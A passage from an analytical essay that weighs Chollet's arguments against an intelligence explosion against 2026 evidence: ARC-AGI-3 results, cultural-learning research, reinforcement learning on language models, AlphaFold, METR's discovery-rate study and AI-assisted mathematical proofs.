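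The same model does much better in the setup with the better memory, which gives some support to claim 2, that surroundings limit what a mind can do. But engineers removed this limit by changing two settings.

### People and models on the same games

Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, when it kept its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that models might win the games but would need much more exploration than people. Instead, once a leading model had worked out how a game behaved, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

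Astra also invented a compact notation for keeping track of each game. In a separate test where it could run code, it built its own tools. In the maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

People were still much cheaper. They received $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 for each game they tried, plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for the whole set of hidden games. Accuracy alone can mislead because costs vary so much between systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

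### What the scores say about claim 1

Of the three tests, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to being one that could refute claim 1. Each game has its own rules, the hidden games were new to the models, and a single model learned nearly all of them with fewer actions than a typical successful person. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of claim 1, that every mind is too specialized to far outperform people at most of what they do. A defender of that reading would have to argue that the games are too much alike.

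They all have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, as ARC Prize points out. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the whole series may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned the rule well enough to use it on closely related problems.

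Some narrow programs score surprisingly well on ARC. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network only on ARC puzzles. It beat many language models on the first version of the test but scored only 7% on the second. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program with no neural network that solves 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. A moderate score is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence. The leading models are a different case because they can also write software and prove theorems.

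The scores are less informative about learning efficiency, which Chollet set out to measure. His formula divides by priors as well as experience, and nobody knows how much a large model's training has taught it about puzzles and games. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, for example. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes within a game but not what it learned beforehand. Astra may need fewer moves than a person but have needed vastly more information in training. The scores therefore show that AI can now handle unfamiliar problems of this kind, but not that it learns as efficiently as people do.

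### Doubts about any single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, question whether minds can be ranked by intelligence at all. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They accept that it comes in degrees, but argue that any way of combining countless goals and environments into one number is arbitrary, because another set of weights would be just as reasonable and could give a very different result.

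They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and liable to make mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that neither a few silly errors nor a high score on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence. GPT-5.6 is a good example, with its mathematical proof and its poor scores on easy games.

This objection applies to Chollet's formula because he assigns a value to each task. Someone who values mathematics will rank systems differently from someone who values driving. Chollet admitted that the choice of values is subjective and recommended human tasks as the standard. The choice matters less as AI improves, because a system that is better than another at every task ranks higher whatever the values are.

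Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that intelligence cannot grow exponentially without a scale for measuring it. But an explosion needs only one self-improving ability, as Chalmers argued. Researchers can measure how quickly AI systems improve AI without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### A ratio with an upper limit

Chollet has been more open to the possibility of AGI in later remarks than he was in his essay, although he has often disagreed with the industry about how to reach it. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) discusses an earlier remark in which he argued that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The remark has held up poorly as a judgement of OpenAI, whose models made the largest jumps on two of his three tests, but it assumes that researchers can make progress towards AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability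 to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

He was also sceptical that AI would speed up research. In May 2024 he wrote that using language models to produce 100 times more papers would slow science down, because a shortage of low-quality papers was not what held research back. By September 2026 his foundation was considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements help it make further ones. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027 and will be about inventing new ideas. The foundation now treats self-improvement as a question for experiments, though planning to measure it does not amount to predicting that it will run away.

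Chollet has also given a new reason to doubt that machines will become vastly more intelligent than people. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means that a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, and that there is a limit to how efficiently it can do this. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less once the ball is nearly round. By Towell's account, Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit. He accepts that machines will have advantages in speed and memory, but says people can get most of these from external tools.

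His 2019 formula does imply a limit of this kind. A learner that finds the shortest solution must get all the information in it from priors or experience, so priors and experience add up to at least about 1. Generalization difficulty is never more than 1, so with value and skill set to 1, the score cannot go much above 1. The fast learner in the earlier example is already as efficient as it can be on that task.

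But the formula doesn't show that people are near the limit, and in 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume they were. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the typical person is not near it, at least as measured by the number of moves taken in a game, though Astra's training makes the comparison unequal.

Towell grants that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but only on the kinds of problems their ancestors faced. He also argues that tools cannot make up for a small working memory. A notebook can store 500 facts, but its owner can still think about only a few of them at once. He contrasts this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which processes interactions between a great many parts of a molecule together. AlphaFold trained on a large amount of data, so it is not evidence that machines learn more efficiently than people, but it does show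 that a machine can be far more useful than a person at a problem without having a better conversion ratio.

Speed and the number of copies matter even more for an intelligence explosion. They have physical limits too, but nothing suggests that those limits are near the human level. If people already learn at 80% of the maximum efficiency, a perfect learner would be only 25% better. But 1,000 copies of an AI as good as a human researcher, each thinking 100 times faster, could do 100,000 years of human thinking every year. A limit on learning efficiency does not help to estimate how much progress that would bring, which depends on bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments, and on how often the copies duplicated one another's work.

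## Language models and the claim that intelligence lives in civilization

Chollet's claim 3 was that people keep most of their intelligence outside their brains. He concluded from it that a superhuman AI would contribute to AI research in much the same way as one more scientist. In 2017 nobody could test this with a machine, because no machine had learned much from the knowledge stored outside people's brains. Language models have since learned from a large part of what people have written down.

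### What people owe to culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected much of the evidence for Chollet's starting point. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people outdo other animals mainly because they learn from one another, so knowledge builds up over generations until nobody could work it all out alone. In one of his examples, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. When the explorers made their own, they probably skipped the steps that make it safe to eat, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it. An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) also supports this view. They gave the same tests to about 100 chimpanzees and 100 two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space,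 quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

Henrich calls a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain" and expects larger, better-connected ones to invent more. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. Tasmania is a more disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia over 10,000 years ago, and its few thousand people later stopped making some of their tools. Henrich thinks the population was too small to keep the skills alive, but some archaeologists think people dropped tools they no longer needed. The evidence that individuals depend on culture is very strong, but it is less certain how much group size matters.

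### Chiang's version of the claim

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the clearest restatement of claim 3 in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. He asked what an intelligence explosion would look like in people. Someone with an IQ of 300 would have to find a way to raise another person's IQ to 350, who would then have to find a way to reach 400, and so on. Chiang saw no reason to think that being intelligent lets anyone do this. But he thought that civilization as a whole improves itself. For example, someone who uses Arabic numerals can multiply far more easily than an equally clever person who uses Roman ones. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to his essay, mostly accepts this point about civilization.

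Unlike Chollet, Chiang thought innovation was accelerating, because billions of people now use the same mental tools. He allowed that AI programs might replace those people, but thought developers would first have to reproduce much of civilization in software. The Manhattan Project recruited its physicists from the populations of the United States and Europe. Only one person in several thousand can earn a PhD in physics, so Chiang suggested that it might take several thousand human-level AIs to get one that could.

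This is the weakest step in his argument. Societies need large populations to find physicists because people vary and each one has to learn physics separately. Once a developer has one program as good as a physicist, running 1,000 copies takes more chips but no further searching or teaching.

### Training on the written record

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p, so the loss is two bits at a probability of 25% and one bit at 50%. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its average loss over trillions of tokens. Someone who knows chemistry can better predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, so the network has to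 pick up some of what the writers knew.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. A person reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 250,000 years to read that much. The text would fill roughly 60 terabytes, but the model takes up only about 0.7 terabytes, so it can't have stored everything word for word. It keeps patterns, common facts and methods, and loses much of the detail.

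This training confirms a large part of claim 3. The network starts with random settings, and nearly everything it can do after training depends on what people wrote. If most human intelligence were inside individual brains and were never written down, training on text would not have produced a machine that could write software or explain physics.

It also undermines Chollet's conclusion. A person can absorb only a tiny part of civilization's knowledge, which is one reason each scientist contributes only a little. A model can absorb a large part of that knowledge in months, and its developer can then copy the model. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky asked whether a superhuman AI really couldn't "eat the Internet". Models far less capable than he had in mind have already done most of that. He also asked why externalized intelligence should slow down an AI with a fast connection to its own tools. Language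 models now search documents and run programs. They still depend on these tools but use them much faster than people do.

However, training on civilization's written records does not give a language model all of civilization's abilities. The records leave out much of what an experienced technician knows, and a model trained on every chemistry paper still depends on someone to run the next experiment.

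Yudkowsky thought that people work together so inefficiently that one strong mind could beat a great many of them. His example was a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, defeated thousands of people who discussed their moves online. The match shows that adding players does not add much strength. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's games, so the match is weak evidence about what one mind could do without the culture it inherited.

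### Language models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, applied an idea close to claim 3 to language models. They argued that a language model summarizes what millions of people have written, much as a market price summarizes what millions of buyers and sellers know without any of them understanding the whole economy. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants. They thought the models could change society as much as printing did. But they considered it a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents, and argued that making them bigger would not turn them into agents.

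Farrell and colleagues listed abilities that people have and the models lack, such as acting in a changing world, forming and revising theories about it, and choosing new goals. They accepted that future AI might have these abilities, but said existing systems were very far from having them. The ARC-AGI-3 results are difficult to reconcile with this claim. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of the test's games by acting, and corrected its mistakes. The games are much simpler than the real world, and Astra did not choose to play them, but learning them in this way is more than summarizing what others have written.

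Another difficulty is that the source of a system's knowledge does not determine what it can do. People are agents even though, by Henrich's account, they also get most of their knowledge from others.

Farrell has continued to defend the view. New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes him five months later, granting that the models had improved but noting that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking less about AGI. That is weak evidence, since executives have many reasons to change their tone. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making. If this is a claim about categories, no test result could refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect slow progress, since a technology made from human culture could still speed up AI research.

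### Practice on checkable answers

Farrell and colleagues also wrote that language models have no conception of truth and falsity. By then, developers were already using reinforcement learning to train models to give correct answers as well as likely ones. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a reward when they work, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check many of the answers, and it is the main one behind reasoning models such as o3.

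DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an unusually pure example, a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek began with the base model of V3, which had learned only to predict text, and repeated these steps:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer.
2. Have it write 16 solutions.
3. Give each solution a reward, r, mostly for getting the right answer.
4. Calculate each solution's advantage, (r − mean)/(standard deviation), using the rewards of all 16.
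5. Adjust the model to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If four of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

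R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in this way, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of reasoning at this stage.

This was only a partial return to learning without human examples. People had written the problems and supplied the answers, and V3 had been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves because even a random game of Go has a winner. A language model that started with random words would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have little to learn from.

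### New abilities or old ones

If practice only brings out abilities that a model learned from text, human writing may limit how far the model can go. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For example, a base model with a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems would score 2% on average with one attempt per problem and 99% with 256. If training raised its chance to 80% on eight problems and lowered it to zero on the other two, its average score with one attempt would rise to 64%, but its score could not exceed 80% with any number of attempts.

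Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. Training seemed to make models more reliable without teaching them to solve anything new.

More recently, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) looked for the source of the improvement in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, except where the trained model preferred a different next token. This happened for only about 4% of tokens, but the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the improvement in accuracy. The table shows the share of 120 AIME problems that each version solved in a larger run.

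| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's performance depended on making the right choice at the right moment, rather than on simple habits. It often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell by more than half.

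Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found stronger evidence of new abilities by training a small model and controlling all of its training. The model learned to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time. For example, the rules ae → c and bc → a turn bae into bc and then into a. The hardest problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only by inventing shortcuts, such as going straight from bae to a. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that its earlier training had never included. But this worked well only if the earlier training had included enough chains of shortening steps, which reinforcement learning then combined into shortcuts.

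Other experiments help explain when practice fails. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing an exact movie quote. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. They argue that rewarding partial progress can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

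Outside help can also improve a model's problem-solving. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared five models and found that ordinary reinforcement learning left the share of problems solved within 256 attempts almost unchanged. When they also gave the models a teacher's solutions to 20 well-chosen problems in each of three rounds, the share rose by 9.8 percentage points.

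These results are fairly easy to reconcile, despite the argument over them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities only if earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

The distinction between old and new abilities also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 correct choices and a base model makes each one correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing is less than one in 10^45, so in practice it cannot do the task. If training raises the figure to 99.9%, the chance of finishing becomes 37%. People make most of their discoveries by combining steps they already know, so a model that learns those steps from human text is not limited to results people have already reached. AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had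 proved before.

Claim 3 is still a problem for a system that tries to improve entirely by itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that AI agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, and that self-improvement needs varied input. This fits Henrich's account, in which a larger group invents more partly because its members know different things. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 15.6 different openings among 16 solutions from the base model, but 3.2 among 16 from the trained model. A thousand copies of one AI may therefore contribute much less than a thousand different researchers, unless their developer gives them different data, tools or tasks.

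### What became of "AGI Zero"

Yudkowsky's argument can also be tested against language models. He suggested, as a possibility and not a forecast, that an "AGI Zero" might teach itself to reason and do science. He mentioned learning from online papers, but his main example was AlphaGo Zero, which had learned nothing from human games.

General AI models instead learned from human text first and practised on problems afterwards. DeepSeek reports that training V3 on text alone took about 2.7 million chip-hours. No single project gained a large lead over the others. In November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek published its training method in detail, and other researchers used it in several of the experiments described above. This is closer to Hanson's 2008 argument that many parties would make progress by sharing improvements.

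Yudkowsky partly answered this in 2017, when he wrote that it matters little whether an AI is one agent or a hundred if they behave as one. Competing companies do not behave as one, though the many copies of a model inside a single company might. The number of competitors does not determine how fast they all improve.

Machines did not learn to reason by Yudkowsky's route, but it may yet work, and some of the pioneers of reinforcement learning still want to build something like AGI Zero. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, has founded Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods that DeepMind used for games. According to Sovereign AI (2026), a British fund that has invested in the company, it aims to learn beyond the limits of human-generated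 data. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes a similar effort by Rich Sutton, who thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

### Protein folding

Yudkowsky asked whether a superhuman AI could not "crack the protein folding problem and deploy arbitrary biological systems". A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. They had been trying to predict the shape from the order for about 50 years. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes about as accurately as laboratory measurements for most of the proteins in CASP, a regular competition that tests prediction programs on newly measured shapes before they become public.

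John Jumper and colleagues explained how AlphaFold works in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The program first finds similar proteins in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch when the protein folds. A neural network combines many such clues with what it has learned from known protein shapes, and refines its prediction several times.

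AlphaFold learned protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories had contributed about 170,000 structures since 1971. DeepMind then used a trained version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, and trained a new version on both the laboratory structures and the most confident predictions. Training partly on its own predictions made AlphaFold more accurate, but it first needed the laboratory data to make predictions good enough to learn from.

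AlphaFold's success partly supports both sides. Chollet was right that it would depend on externalized intelligence, since it was built on half a century of shared measurements and a public competition that showed researchers which methods worked. Few other sciences have such a large, well-organized archive. But Chollet had also argued that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more than a smart person. AlphaFold had no general intelligence, yet it did something no person could do. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over 1,000 times as many as laboratories had measured.

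Yudkowsky was right that a machine could solve the problem, though a specialized program did it, not the superhuman general mind he had imagined. He also described an AI that could solve the reverse problem, finding a chain that folds into a chosen shape, and then build its own molecular machinery without relying on the human economy. That second part has not happened. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jumper and Hassabis, has used AI to design many new proteins, but people still have to make and test each one in a laboratory, and many of the designs fail.

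## Whether AI has sped up science and mathematics

Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly (claim 5) covered both mathematics, where a computer can check a proof by itself, and fields such as biology, where people have to run experiments. He also thought that exceptional minds do not solve major outstanding problems. AI has since helped solve several of the most famous problems in mathematics. There is less evidence from other sciences, and it points to much less change.

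### Looking for a change of slope

In August 2026 METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, published *How much has discovery accelerated?* It gathered all the records of discoveries it could find, plotted them over time, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might start to show. It counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster algorithm. It was mainly interested in total discoveries, whether or not AI was credited, because AI can speed up a field by helping people as well as by working alone.

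A change in a trend's slope is better evidence than a company's announcement of an AI discovery, since people might soon have made the same discovery anyway. But it doesn't show whether the cause was AI or something else that changed in the same year. METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, that mathematics had probably accelerated, and that algorithm optimization showed no clear change. It used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warned that mistakes probably remained after its checks. The study covers only public discoveries.

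### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit. The table gives METR's counts for four makers of widely used software, with the 2026 figures converted to a yearly rate. OpenSSL encrypts internet connections, and cURL transfers files.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | 2026 rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 total linked to AI |
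|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

Few of the Firefox and Microsoft reports credit AI, so it is uncertain how much AI contributed to the increase in reports. Many people may have used AI without saying so. Companies may also have paid for more conventional searches because they feared attackers using AI.

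Chollet objected that counting papers ignores their importance, and the same objection applies to counting vulnerabilities. METR found that severe vulnerabilities had generally increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of all known vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers sometimes take years to exploit a flaw, so the gap may narrow. In cURL, however, reports above the lowest severity level rose from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

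The increase may not last. A program has a limited number of flaws at any time, so a much better search could find most of them, and discoveries could then slow, as they did for the later researchers in Chollet's 2012 simulation.

### Mathematics before the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint site arXiv in July 2026, about twice as many as in January. METR measured discovery by looking at lists of open problems rather than by counting papers. Mathematicians had drawn up the lists earlier, so no one could choose the problems after seeing what AI can solve.

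AI had helped with three entries on these lists by August. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from the 18 problems that Stephen Smale set in 1998 for the next century. The other two were from Ben Green's list of 100, and one of those was only half solved. Mathematicians had been solving Green's problems at a steady rate of just under two a year. Progress on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry had not sped up, and AI had solved none of them. Solutions to the many problems Paul Erdős left seemed to have sped up, but METR had to estimate their dates, and part of the rise came in 2024 for reasons it could not explain. METR considered the evidence from all these lists weak.

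Other tests from before the autumn suggest moderate progress. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By late July 2026, AI had solved three of the 50 research problems in a collection that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes. Epoch AI, the publisher of the brief, studies trends in AI. It wrote that even AI's most impressive contributions to mathematics had so far only applied known techniques.

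### Seven flat lines

The seven optimization records cover two contests to train a small neural network quickly, a prize for compressing text, the commercial solver Gurobi, a public library of hard optimization problems, the chess engine Stockfish, and the theory of matrix multiplication. Stockfish gained about 50 Elo points a year between 2013 and 2026 on unchanged hardware, with no sign of acceleration. In one of the training contests, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had previously made improvements as large.

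This puzzled METR, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January 2026 that AI beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial expense. The seven flat lines are weaker evidence of no change than they appear. Gurobi's record ends with its 2025 release, so it cannot reflect any change that began in 2026, and METR judged the data from the compression prize too sparse to interpret.

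METR offered four possible reasons why AI had sped up some fields more than others:

1. People may have spent more on using AI in some fields.
2. Language models may be better suited to some kinds of problem.
3. Companies may be keeping some discoveries secret.
4. Some records may be too poor to reveal an acceleration.

Spending probably explains part of the rise in vulnerabilities, since Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free access to one of its models for finding and fixing them. It is a less convincing explanation for the contest to train a small language model. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek said people had already used a lot of AI on that contest with little result.

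Companies plausibly keep valuable methods of training AI secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models help with building leading AI systems. But secrecy can hardly explain Stockfish, which is open-source and accepts improvements from anyone.

### From September to November

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could become infinitely fast at some point. OpenAI's AI agents proved that it could. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars. That is about 100 years of nonstop work for one agent. The agents relied heavily on a strategy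 that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing.

A month later, OpenAI released hundreds more papers from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The papers solve or make substantial progress on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The results include faster ways to multiply whole numbers and to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. They also include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems that nobody can solve quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the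 proof uses a completely new construction, so Epoch's remark about known techniques was soon out of date.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that if the proofs held up, his field had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. But a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes one prompt and a computer can check many of the answers.

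### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose someone planning a party has a list of conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". Each condition has three parts, and at least one of them must hold. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every condition. With n possible guests there are 2^n lists, which is about a billion for 30 people.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and many proofs that other problems are hard assume it.

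OpenAI announced in October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Its model had found an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow gives it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is roughly

2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))).

As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant factor hidden by the O were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent would still equal n for 65,536 guests. It would be about 10% below n for a billion guests, and would fall to half of n only at about 10^77 guests.

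Anthropic published its own refutation a day after OpenAI's, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input, although people had supplied the question and all the earlier mathematics the model learned from. People also supplied much of the explanation afterwards. According to a label on the paper, its contributors understand only "some parts" of it, but within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs.

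### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that if this is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

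In August 2026, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the hypothesis that he and Claude had produced together.

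Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He counted dozens of steps that astonished him, including Claude's suggestion for how long a chain of constructions should be.

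The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. He pointed to months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Konstantin Kakaes, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, also thought that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have needed its human guide. The failed attempt in August fits this view, although Claude may also have improved between August and November.

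Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, writing that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected one in about 2035, so the result shows that informed people had underestimated AI at mathematics. It is less clear whether the methods carry over as he expects. A computer can easily test a chess engine or time a training run, yet METR had found no acceleration in either by August.

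Chollet's remark about exceptional minds has failed as a general rule. AI systems have solved major open problems, many of them from a single prompt, using existing mathematics. His point that nobody solves such problems alone has held up better, since the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both depended on particular people's ideas and a large body of earlier work.

### Algorithms in theory and in practice

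One of METR's seven flat lines has now changed direction sharply. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians look for methods that need only about n^ω, with ω as low as possible. Their six improvements after 2010 lowered the record for ω from 2.3737 to 2.3713. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined.

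But ω describes how the work grows as matrices get larger without limit, so a method with a lower ω can still be slower on every matrix a computer can hold. The 3-SAT algorithm has the same weakness. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the programs people use to solve such problems in practice. METR's other six records measure what programs achieve on real computers. None of the autumn's theorems directly affects those records, so METR's finding on algorithms needs correcting for theory but not, so far, for practice.

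### Proofs that nobody has read

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers confirmed the proof was correct within a day. They checked that the code stated the hypothesis in its standard form, ran without errors, and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

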